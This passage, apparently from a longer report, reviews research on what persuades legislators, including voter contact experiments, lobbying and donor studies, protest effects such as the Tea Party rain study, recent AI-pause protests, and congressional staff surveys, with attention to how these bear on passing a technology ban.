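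The government adopted about 18 percent of the policy changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 percent of those that four in five supported. Interest groups also had influence, business groups more than mass-membership ones. When Gilens and Page held affluent people's opinions and interest groups' positions constant, middle-income citizens' opinions had almost no effect. Even when about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time.

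Critics accept the data but question the conclusions. Omar Bashir noted in 2015 that the statistical model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. He also ran it on simulated data and found that it tended to underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens. Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of those, and middle-income people on 47 percent.

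Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard's review, *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies of this question. On average, policy followed the views of affluent people somewhat more closely than those of others. The gap depended heavily on method and was larger when researchers put several income groups into one model than when they analysed each group separately. Richer people seem to have some advantage, but Gilens and Page's near-zero effect for everyone else seems too extreme.

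None of these studies isolates technology bans, and pollsters mostly ask about proposals that are already in the news. The studies therefore provide some evidence about whether a popular, well-known ban would pass, but very little about how a ban becomes well known.

### What leads legislators' attention?

Birkland's work on disasters comes closer to that earlier stage. He compared news coverage and congressional testimony before and after the events he studied, and found that Congress's reaction depended on more than the damage. Scientists and engineers who studied earthquakes used each new one to press for research and stronger buildings. No comparable group of experts did this after hurricanes, and testimony then dealt more with relief for victims. The contrast fits his view that an event's effect depends partly on who is already organised. But he measured attention, and a hearing after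 a disaster may not lead to any action.

More recent studies use social media to see who raises a subject first. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, summarises a study by researchers there and elsewhere. They collected more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, by politicians, news outlets and members of the public, and used AI to sort them by topic. State legislators took up subjects raised by members of Congress and by people in their own states, particularly committed partisans who followed state politics closely. Local news outlets had a moderate influence, while presidents and national outlets had little.

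That result may help explain the geoengineering bills, since a small group of attentive partisans could be enough to put a subject before a state legislature. But the study tracked broad policy topics, so it could not show whether these people persuade legislators to vote for a specific ban.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked a similar question about artificial intelligence, testing whether members of Congress tweeted more about it in weeks of unusually heavy public discussion. He gathered 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag "#AI" from 2017 to 2019, all 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles.

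A rise of one standard deviation in public tweets, a fairly large weekly swing, went with about 1.5 more congressional tweets than the usual 6.7, or 22 percent. A rise of one standard deviation in congressional tweets went with only 2 percent more public discussion, so the public appeared to lead. A second model, which included the newspaper and looked at effects over the following weeks, gave a similar result. By contrast, Schiff cites a 2019 study of 100 policy topics by Pablo Barberá and colleagues as finding that the general public does not lead Congress's priorities.

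The pattern held for discussion of AI and the economy, but not for discussion of AI ethics, which included safety. Yet the share of Congress members' AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost zero to about half over the period, probably because of something other than public tweets. The estimated effect for ethics was a 13 percent increase, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the study could have missed a real effect.

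Schiff warns that outside events may have moved both groups at once, which would make the public look more influential than it was. People who used the hashtag were also unlikely to be typical voters, and many were probably enthusiasts or worked in the field. Members of Congress sent fewer than three tweets about AI per seat in three years, and a tweet takes much less commitment than a hearing. The data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release brought AI to a mass audience, so they cover a period when few voters had reason to contact a legislator about it.

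## Field experiments on what changes legislators' behaviour

In his study of tweets about AI, Schiff could not rule out that outside events had influenced the public and Congress at the same time. Field experiments avoid this problem through random assignment, but political scientists have run few of them on legislators. Most of those dealt with state bills that attracted little attention.

### Emails and calls from voters

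Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes how Bergan randomly divided 120 of the state's more than 400 legislators into two groups. The coalition used email software to direct its supporters' messages to only one group. *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023) estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points.

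That is a large effect for an average of about three emails per legislator in the contacted group, the figure given in *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay suggests that three may have been enough because each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. The estimate is probably imprecise. If the two groups were equal in size and about half the members supported the bills, a simple comparison would give a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 38 percentage points. Adjusting for members' usual voting habits could narrow that range.

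In 2011 Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment on all 148 Michigan legislators. A health group wanted a law requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm telephoned voters, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. Bergan and Cole assigned each legislator to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, or none. Bergan reports in a summary for the London School of Economics that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The difference was statistically significant, but small experiments tend to overstate effects, because only a large difference stands out from chance in a small sample.

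Calls beyond the lowest target made no detectable difference. Bergan's explanation is that state legislators rarely hear from voters on most issues, so a handful of calls gets their attention. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* offers another explanation, that technology has made extra messages so easy to send that legislators can no longer learn much from how many they receive. In its survey of state legislators, message volume had no effect on more prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones.

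Legislators also discount messages they disagree with. Bergan and two colleagues asked local elected officials to judge an imaginary email about the minimum wage, randomly varying the position it took. Officials thought writers they disagreed with understood the issue less and were less sincere and less representative of the community. They thought writers who cited a study understood the issue better. The experiment measured officials' opinions of the writer, which may not predict how they vote.

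A campaign also has to persuade people to write, and messages that win agreement can fail to do this. Magee describes an experiment in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline sent emails about climate change to 101,451 people. Warnings about threats to food or personal health made recipients' opinions more pro-environmental, but cut petition signatures by 15 and 13 percent respectively. In a later experiment, emphasising the health benefits of action raised signatures. Campaigners for a ban usually stress the harm a technology could do, so they may face the same trade-off.

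### Polls and briefings

Some legislators may not know what their voters want. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested whether telling them changes their votes. During a special session of New Mexico's legislature in summer 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their district's opinion.

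Polling can therefore make legislators less likely to vote for a ban that is unpopular in their districts, but only if the polling is local. The national poll that campaigners commissioned on the Chemical Weapons Convention was too small for individual members to learn much about their own voters.

Alexander Coppock reanalysed the New Mexico data in 2014 and concluded that the poll results had also influenced legislators who did not receive them, which nearly doubled the total effect. He withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2017) after other researchers found a coding error. His corrected best estimate was that receiving the results lowered support for the bill by 25 points, but the 95 percent range ran from a fall of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5. The range is wide partly because he estimated direct and indirect effects together, though one vote in one small legislature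 can't support very precise conclusions anyway.

Adam Zelizer tested whether information about a bill changes legislators' support for it. In 2015, as a doctoral student, he interned for the veterans' caucus of an unnamed southern state legislature. He researched 16 veterans' bills and briefed about 75 legislators on four randomly chosen bills each, according to *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a Niskanen Center interview with him. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), he reports that the briefings raised cosponsorship by 60 percent. Few members cosponsored any given bill, so the increase was only about five percentage points, or one extra cosponsor for every 20 times he briefed a legislator on a bill.

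Zelizer pointed out a drafting flaw in one of the bills, and the members he briefed on it became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This suggests that a poorly drafted ban could lose support as legislators learn more about it. The briefings also persuaded members who were already inclined to support a bill, but not those who weren't, which fits Hall and Deardorff's view that information helps allies more than it converts opponents.

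Zelizer later found that briefing a legislator also influenced that legislator's office mate, with an effect about 60 percent as large. Legislators in this state shared offices, and their assistants talked all day. He doubts that the effect would spread this way on prominent or contested issues, on which legislators already have better information. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), reports another experiment in which group discussion appeared to make support for bills less partisan. If that held in Congress, it could help a ban that needs votes from both parties.

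Christian Fong's research suggests that members of Congress also take cues from colleagues. When a member joined a committee in the middle of a session, colleagues who regularly cosponsored that member's bills began to vote with that member more often on the committee's subjects, by about four votes a session. The committee seats weren't assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than Zelizer's.

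*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on AI policy that Daniel Schiff, who ran the study of tweets, helped run. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank.

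"Engagement" in this study meant clicking a link to further material, or registering for or attending the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control group and stories raised it by 34 percent, and the two were about equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 3 percent of control offices had engaged, the rate would rise to about 3.8 percent with expert information and 4 percent with stories. A click may also come from an aide, and it does not commit the legislator to anything.

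In a summary for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff add that emails about AI's social and ethical effects drew as much engagement as those about the economy and competition with China, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices in states without AI laws were more likely to engage, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources. So a story about harm can get legislators' offices to read about a new subject, but the experiment did not test whether legislators would support any particular law, let alone a ban.

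### Research from lobbyists

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments, conducted between 2016 and 2018, that tested whether similar research persuades legislators when it comes from a lobbyist. In the first, in a southern state's lower house, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met some legislators in person, and a legislative staffer gave other members the same information. In the other three, in a northern state, lobbyists emailed legislators research on college funding and asked them to tweet their support.

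| Experiment | Who provided the research | Measure of support | Control group | Contacted group | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Volunteer advocate | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| South, 2016 | Legislative staffer | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| North, 2016 | A college's lobbyist | Tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
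| North, 2017 | The same lobbyist | Tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| North, 2018 | Head of a college association | Tweets | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

In the first three experiments, the 95 percent ranges for lobbyists (about two standard errors either side of the estimate) make a gain of more than about three points unlikely. The fourth experiment is less informative because nobody in either group tweeted.

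Camp and colleagues conclude that the staffer persuaded legislators and the advocate did not. Their evidence is weaker than the raw percentages suggest, because the staffer happened to be assigned two unusually popular bills more often than the others. Adjusting for this cut the estimated gain from ten points to four, with a range of roughly −2 to +10. Zelizer's earlier briefings are better evidence that staff can persuade legislators, though Zelizer was himself the staffer in them.

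The experiments also left out much of what lobbyists do. The bills had already been drafted, so the lobbyists had no chance to shape them. In one experiment, the college's lobbyist was unwilling to leave contact with party leaders to chance, so the researchers excluded those leaders. The 2018 experiment also excluded important committee leaders. Party and committee leaders would decide whether a ban gets a hearing or a vote.

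Other experiments suggest that the messenger and the setting matter. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. They also cite work by Christian Grose and colleagues, who found that lobbying legislative staff raised their legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points. The lobbying worked only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, not when they met in the capitol.

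### Donors and a chemical ban

One of the few experiments in Congress involved a House bill to ban a chemical. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes how CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, sought more cosponsors for the bill in the summer of 2013. The group asked 191 House offices to meet about a dozen of its local members. All the offices belonged to representatives of one party who had not cosponsored the bill. Every member who agreed to attend had given money to political campaigns, but the group told only 64 offices, chosen at random, about the donations. Its emails to the other 127 called the visitors "local constituents".

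The representative or chief of staff met the visitors in 8 of the 64 offices that knew they were donors (12.5 percent) and in 3 of the other 127 (2.4 percent). When other senior staff are included, the figures rise to 18.8 and 5.5 percent. If knowing about the donations had no effect, differences this large would arise less than 1 percent of the time. The difference was less certain for meetings with the representative only (7.8 against 2.4 percent). Offices that knew about the donations were not clearly more likely to grant a meeting of any kind. Revealing the donations seems mostly to have affected how senior an official the visitors met.

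The emails did not say that the visitors had donated to the representative. Offices may have hoped for future donations or taken the wording as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

Access did not visibly increase support for the bill. The House never voted on it. Nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of their offices had never answered the meeting request. Kalla and Broockman say these numbers are too small to show whether access affects cosponsorship.

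Donations seemed to matter less in earlier laboratory experiments. Magee describes two studies by Michelle Chin in which congressional staff drew up imaginary schedules. The staff favoured constituents over others but gave no significant advantage to political action committees, which raise money for campaigns. Both results could be right, since CREDO's visitors were all constituents and the experiment tested which of them got senior attention. Staff may also have been more impartial when they knew researchers were studying them.

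Besides donations, a voter's name can affect how offices treat them. Magee also reports an experiment by Daniel Butler and David Broockman, who emailed state legislators 4,859 requests for help with registering to vote. Legislators answered 60.5 percent of those signed "Jake Mueller" and 55.3 percent of those signed "DeShawn Jackson". A campaign's results may therefore depend partly on who its supporters appear to be.

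### How many messages change a result

If the Michigan effect held in a chamber of 100 and every member received calls in favour of a ban, each member's chance of voting yes would rise by 12 percentage points, adding 12 expected votes. At 22 calls per member, that would take 2,200 calls, or about 183 per extra vote. But the extra votes would change the result only if the ban would otherwise have fallen short by 12 votes or fewer.

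| Votes without the campaign | Votes with 12 more | If 51 votes are needed | If 60 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42 | Still fails | Still fails |
| 42 | 54 | Now passes | Still fails |
| 50 | 62 | Now passes | Now passes |
| 55 | 67 | Would have passed anyway | Now passes |
| 70 | 82 | Would have passed anyway | Would have passed anyway |

If every vote total from 0 to 100 were equally likely without the campaign, 12 extra votes would change the result about 12 percent of the time. A campaign that reached only 25 members would add three votes and change the result about 3 percent of the time. For a typical proposed ban the chance is probably lower, because most bills never get a vote.

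Some past votes were close enough for a shift of this size to matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention had seven votes more than it needed in 1997, so losing 12 would have defeated it. But 12 more votes would not have passed Packwood's amendment on CFC sprays or the 1998 motion to take up the cloning ban, which each fell at least 18 votes short.

*Writing Your Representatives* estimates how many messages it takes to change one outcome. It multiplies the change in a legislator's vote per message by the number of legislators and by the chance that each one-point shift in votes changes the outcome. To be cautious, it assumes smaller effects than Bergan's two experiments found. The chance of changing an outcome comes from congressional voting records. For Congress, the estimate adjusts for population and then doubles the number of messages needed, because members of Congress probably get more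 mail per voter and face more lobbying.

The median estimate is 17,000 messages for the Michigan legislature, with a 90 percent range of 6,200 to 130,000. Making 22 calls to each of Michigan's 148 legislators would take 3,256 calls. The chance of changing the result would be about 19 percent at the median estimate, 53 percent at the low end of the range, and 2.5 percent at the high end. For Congress, the median is 2.2 million messages, with a range of 810,000 to 17 million. That median is more than 4,000 messages for each of the 535 members, or about three weeks of the mail a typical office received in 2013.

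These figures are a rough guide at best, and the essay's stated confidence in its conclusions is only weak to moderate. Its formula assumes that every message has the same effect, but in Michigan 65 calls had no more effect than 22. If the first few calls have most of the effect, a small campaign spread across many legislators would achieve more than the formula implies, and a huge one would achieve less. The estimate also starts from votes that took place, so it leaves out the work of getting a ban to the floor. It covers only one vote, though a ban may need to win several.

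### From quiet state bills to contested bans

Bergan expects contact to have less effect on publicised and polarising issues. The parties had not taken clear positions on school bullying, and it received little news coverage. At least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill, but no large industry stood to lose from it. The New Hampshire smoking bills may be a closer comparison to a technology ban, since bars and tobacco companies had reason to oppose them. But that experiment tested the effect of supporters' emails, not the effect of an organised response from industry.

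A company with a lot to lose from a ban can pay for calls of its own. If each side's calls had the same effect, they might roughly cancel out. Alternatively, the side that called first might keep an advantage, or legislators might start to ignore both. We can't tell which from these experiments, because none of them randomly varied the strength of both campaigns.

The scale of Congress is another problem. In Michigan, 22 calls over two weeks probably stood out, but a congressional office that gets 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week could easily overlook them. Repeating the experiment in the Senate would also give imprecise results, because there are only 100 senators and many would already have firm positions on a well-known ban.

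Most of these experiments took place after someone had written a bill, and none measured whether contact leads to a hearing. Because each committee has only one chair, researchers testing this would need to randomly choose which chairs to contact from similar committees in many states, then track which chairs later held hearings on a ban.

Contact could matter more for a new technology because legislators may not yet have a settled view of it and their parties may not have taken sides, much as with bullying in Michigan. That advantage could disappear once companies and party leaders declare their positions, so calls made before a ban becomes prominent may do more than the same number made in the week of the vote.

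## Studies of whether protest reaches legislators

Protest can influence legislators directly, by showing them that people care about an issue. It can also change public opinion, votes, or news coverage.

These effects are hard to measure, because people protest most when opinion is already shifting, and legislators may be responding to that shift rather than to the protests. Researchers have tried to get around this by showing politicians invented protests, or by using chance events such as the weather.

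### What politicians notice about a protest

In spring 2015, 269 Belgian national and regional politicians each watched two invented television reports of a march for a more humane asylum system. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) varied four features that the sociologist Charles Tilly thought gave a protest its force: worthiness (behaving like respectable citizens), unity (agreeing on what to ask for), numbers (turnout), and commitment (seeming likely to persist).

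After each report, the politicians rated the importance of the issue, their agreement with the protesters and their willingness to act, on scales from 0 to 10. The table gives the average difference in ratings between the strong and weak versions of each feature. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Feature | Strong version | Weak version | Importance | Agreement | Willingness to act |
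|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Calm, no incidents | Broken windows, arrests | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Unity | One demand | Some marched for peace in Syria instead | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
| Numbers | Over 5,000, more than expected | About 500, fewer than expected | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Commitment | Second march, another planned | Nothing further planned | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

A protest that was strong on all four features scored 6.4 for agreement, against 5.3 for one that was weak on all four. The politicians' existing views mattered much more, with predicted scores of 8.6 for the most sympathetic type of politician and 2.4 for the least. Wouters and Walgrave suspect that protests about newer issues have more influence, because politicians have had less time to form firm views. If so, protests about a new technology would influence politicians more than protests about asylum.

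But the politicians stated these intentions minutes after watching a report the researchers had asked them to watch. Outside the study, a legislator may miss the news that day or hear from opponents the next. The report of a large march also said that turnout had beaten expectations, so we can't tell whether the politicians were impressed by the size of the march or by the fact that it was larger than expected.

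Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, got a different ranking. She asked 1,003 local politicians how they would react to a housing protest in their own municipality. They were more willing to listen to the protesters, meet them and raise the issue within their party when the protest was peaceful than when some protesters were squatting in an empty house. A crowd of 500 instead of 10 made them more likely to raise the issue within their party and to want police there, but not significantly more willing to listen to the protesters or meet them. Whether the protesters asked for a specific policy or a general solution made no clear difference.

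The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a march of 500 people was the small one in the first experiment and the large one in the second. Leuschner argues that politicians respond to protesters they think are their own voters. On average, the politicians guessed that 29 percent of the crowd had voted for them, and they guessed higher when the protest was peaceful. Left-wing politicians were about as willing to listen to the squatters as to peaceful protesters, perhaps because they assumed squatters vote for the left.

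Evidence from real protests is more mixed. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations affected how much attention an issue received in parliament, government and legislation, partly through news coverage. In Britain, Oxford Population Health reports that pro-climate arguments in parliamentary debates increased when climate protests took place, but so did arguments for delay or denial, often in reply. British MPs whose constituencies had school strikes in 2019 tweeted slightly more about the climate around those days, but did not speak about it more in the House of Commons. The strikes may still have influenced Parliament as a national movement, or Parliament and the strikers may have been reacting to the same events.

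### Rain and the Tea Party

The best evidence that protest changes how legislators vote comes from the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009 it held rallies in 542 counties, drawing a total of 440,000 to 810,000 people. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared places where it rained that day with places that were just as likely to get rain but stayed dry. Rain kept people at home and had nothing to do with their politics, so later differences between the rainy and dry places probably came from the rallies.

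Eighteen months after the rallies, people in dry districts were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly, compared with an average of 12 percent. In the 2010 House elections, the share of the population voting Republican was about one percentage point higher in dry counties. That is roughly 12 extra Republican votes for each extra protester, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 21. Rain also cut newspaper coverage of the movement by 20 to 25 percent in the week of the rallies.

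Sitting members of the House also responded to the protest. The American Conservative Union, a campaign group, scores members from 0 to 100 on how conservatively they vote. Members from dry and rainy districts had voted alike until 2008, but those from dry districts scored 1.9 to 2.8 points higher in 2009 and 3.2 to 4.3 points higher in 2010. The score is based on 24 votes, so each vote is worth about four points. Good weather on a single day of protest therefore had a small effect on each member, changing about one vote in 24 at most.

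Madestam and colleagues doubt that the rallies worked by informing representatives. Sunshine could make a rally larger without any change in what voters wanted. Representatives might have been misled at first, but they should have corrected the mistake as polls and letters came in. Instead, the effect on their voting did not fade. The researchers think the rallies mattered mainly because strangers met there and went on to form local groups, raise money and persuade their neighbours.

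The method assumes that rain affected politics only through turnout at the rallies. Madestam and colleagues checked rainfall on other dates going back to 1980, and none produced an overall effect as large. But they acknowledge that weather may also have changed news coverage directly. A dry rally also makes better television, and the people who attend may be more likely to return. If so, the rallies still mattered, but the estimate of 12 votes per protester would be too high.

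### Nonviolent and violent protest in the 1960s

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied protests led by Black Americans in the 1960s and early 1970s. Wasow told Science News ("What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism") that when a nonviolent protest made the news, the next day's front page was likely to carry a civil rights headline. When protesters turned violent, the headline was more likely to contain a word like "riot". Public concern also shifted towards civil rights after nonviolent protests and towards crime after violent ones. Wasow found similar changes in what members of Congress talked about.

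According to a summary by PoliSciData, which publishes teaching materials, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.6 to 2.5 percent higher in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, which may have decided that year's presidential election.

The estimate for nonviolent protest may be biased because organisers chose where to march, and counties near a march may already have been moving towards the Democrats for other reasons. To estimate the effect of violent protest, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King. Protesters could not choose where it rained, but a weather system covers a whole region, so hundreds of counties may amount to only a few independent comparisons. Regions also differed politically in 1968 in many ways unrelated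 to rain.

The political scientist Ryan Enos, whom Blei interviewed about the study, warns against applying it to the present, because racial tension in the period it covers was near its peak for the century and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues had found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot made local voters more supportive of spending on public schools, so violence does not always produce a backlash. But the Los Angeles study looked at voters near the riot, and a national election also depends on people who only saw it on television.

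### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Disruptive protest can make a cause less popular and still help the moderate groups within it. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people who read about extreme actions, such as blocking a motorway, became less supportive of the protesters' movement. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, which made the moderate group seem more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect.

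Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues, who polled the British public just before and after a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose slightly. The Fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the finding, and a before-and-after poll can't rule out the effect of other news from the same weeks.

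These studies all measured public opinion. A legislator might also become more willing to meet the moderate group, but could just as easily avoid the subject.

### Protests about AI

The British branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more advanced AI, held its first protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that two people attended, including the organiser. In San Francisco, a more confrontational group, StopAI, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several members. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. StopAI and the hunger strikers mainly made demands of companies, which could have met them without any action by legislators.

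PauseAI has had at least one documented response from legislators. In August 2025, two months after dozens of its supporters protested at Google DeepMind, about 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking a promise on safety testing. PauseAI had organised the letter and asked members of parliament to sign it, so the protest may have contributed little. The signatories asked the company to keep its promise, which is a much smaller step than supporting a ban.

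The protests of autumn 2026 were more frequent, but most were still small. About two dozen people gathered outside a technology conference on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October a new organisation called Irreplaceable held a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a pause until Congress sets rules. About two dozen people attended the San Francisco rally, outside an OpenAI office (KQED, 2026, *'Freeze AI Now'*). PauseAI's largest rally so far, on 21 November, drew around 1,000 people (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Hundreds marched through London on 5 December. By comparison, the 542 Tea Party rallies held on a single day in 2009 drew an average of 815 people each.

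By Wouters and Walgrave's measures, these protests do best on worthiness. At the December march, for example, police reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. The protests show less unity. PauseAI wants a moratorium, while Pull The Plug asks for democratic oversight and regulation. Pull The Plug's invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, public services and the environment. In San Francisco, some signs at the October protest were about data centres' water use. A broad list probably brings out more people, but a legislator who sees the march on the news may not learn that anyone there wants a ban.

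News coverage grew in September, though the protests do not seem to have been the reason. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's British campaign within days, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings from AI researchers about human extinction. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, credited one such warning, saying that "suddenly the message clicks". When campaigners went to Downing Street on 15 September, IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) took its headline from a researcher's estimate of the risk. Some other coverage was hostile. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) put the word "protests" in quotation marks.

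The timing of legislators' actions also suggests that protest had little influence. By 12 September, three days before the Downing Street protest, more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing for international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban almost a month before the October walkout. Earlier protests may have helped in ways that are hard to see, for instance by giving a sympathetic aide a group to call, but this record contains no evidence that a demonstration changed a legislator's position on AI. A study using rain would be unlikely to detect an effect even if there were one, because bad weather can't change turnout much at a rally of two dozen people.

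### When few voters care strongly

Few voters yet choose a candidate because of AI, so a protest about it cannot credibly threaten many legislators. Suppose 1,000 AI protesters each produced 12 votes, the central estimate for the Tea Party rallies. Those 12,000 votes would be enough to decide a close race if they were all in one House district, but only about 28 per district if they were spread evenly across all 435. Twelve votes per protester is a generous estimate, because Tea Party supporters had an obvious party to vote for and opponents of advanced AI do not.

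A small protest might even be worse than none, if it leads a legislator to conclude that hardly anyone cares. The Belgian experiments can't settle this because they compared large protests with small ones and peaceful ones with disruptive ones, but neither study tested how politicians react to an issue without a protest.

Protest probably helps such a cause most by bringing in the few people who will keep working on it. Madestam and colleagues estimate that the 2009 rallies produced 25,000 to 46,000 additional local organisers, or about 57 for every 1,000 protesters. At that rate, PauseAI's November rally would have produced several dozen. That is too few to swing an election, but in Michigan, 22 phone calls made a state legislator more likely to support a bill that few other voters were calling about. A few dozen organisers in one committee chair's district could arrange that many calls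 in an afternoon.

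## What legislators and their staff say persuades them

Researchers can also ask legislators and their aides what persuades them. This is cheaper than an experiment and can cover far more kinds of contact, but it works only if people know what changes their minds and are willing to say so.

### What congressional staff say about contact

The Congressional Management Foundation (CMF), a nonprofit that trains congressional offices, has asked staff much the same question since 2004: if your member hasn't reached a firm decision on an issue, how much influence might each kind of contact have? In 2004, 282 staff responded, and 99 percent said a constituent's visit would have some or a lot of influence. CMF's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011) covers a survey of 260 staff in late 2010, of whom 194 answered this question. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper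 2017) reports a survey from August to October 2015, in which about 190 of 233 staff answered it.

| Contact with the Washington office | "A lot" of influence, 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 97% | 94% |
| Contact from someone who represents other constituents | 36% | 96% | 94% |
| Personal letter | 20% | 90% | 88% |
| Personal email | 19% | 88% | 92% |
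| Phone call | 14% | 86% | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 82% | 83% |
| Form email | 1% | 51% | 56% |

The first column is the most informative, because nearly everything scores well once "some" influence counts. *How to Hug a Porcupine*, a set of training slides from the Congressional Management Foundation, shows a similar gap between constituents and lobbyists in 2015. That year, 54 percent of staff said a visit from a constituent would have a lot of influence, and 7 percent said the same of a visit from a lobbyist.

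Staff have a reason to give flattering answers. An aide who ranks lobbyists above voters makes the boss look bad, even in an anonymous survey, and may not want to believe that ranking either. In the slides, 81 percent of staff said the position of key groups with constituents in the district was very important when they advise their boss on a vote or cosponsorship, but only 21 percent said the same of their party's leaders. Staff probably understated the leaders' influence, since most members vote with their party on most contested bills.

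Answers about money are probably even less reliable. CMF left campaign donations out of its question, partly because most of the staff it surveys do no campaign work. GW Today's *Credibility on Capitol Hill* describes another survey of nearly 3,000 congressional staff and lobbyists, which concluded that credible information wins more attention than a donation. That may be true, but in CREDO's experiment senior officials were several times more likely to meet constituents when the office knew those constituents were donors.

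The Congressional Management Foundation's interests and samples are further reasons for caution. The foundation trains citizens and advocacy groups to approach Congress, so it benefits if people believe that doing so works. Staff who answer its surveys may also be those who care most about constituents. For *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), the foundation invited more than 2,700 senior staff, and 138 of them, about 5 percent, took part.

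Flattery should distort the comparison between personal and form emails much less, because constituents send both. In 2010, 19 percent of staff thought a personal email would have a lot of influence, compared with 1 percent for a form email. One reason may be that 53 percent believed most identical messages were sent without constituents' knowledge or approval. The number of messages seems to matter less than campaigners might expect. About four in five staff told CMF that 30 or fewer similar comments on a social media post would get an office's attention. This fits the Michigan experiment, in which extra calls made no detectable difference.

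In 2015, 91 percent of staff surveyed said it helps when a message explains a bill's effect on the district or state, but only 9 percent said that messages frequently do. One House aide told CMF, "My boss rarely acts if there isn't an impact on his district." This could make it harder to get a technology banned before it has done much damage, because a campaigner who warns of a danger to the whole world may have little to say about any one district.

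Fitch and colleagues add that most of the decisions they have in mind are small, such as whether to cosponsor a little-known bill, and that many other factors affect the few high-profile decisions. Their results are therefore a better guide to finding a ban's first cosponsors than to winning its final vote.

### Legislators often misjudge their voters
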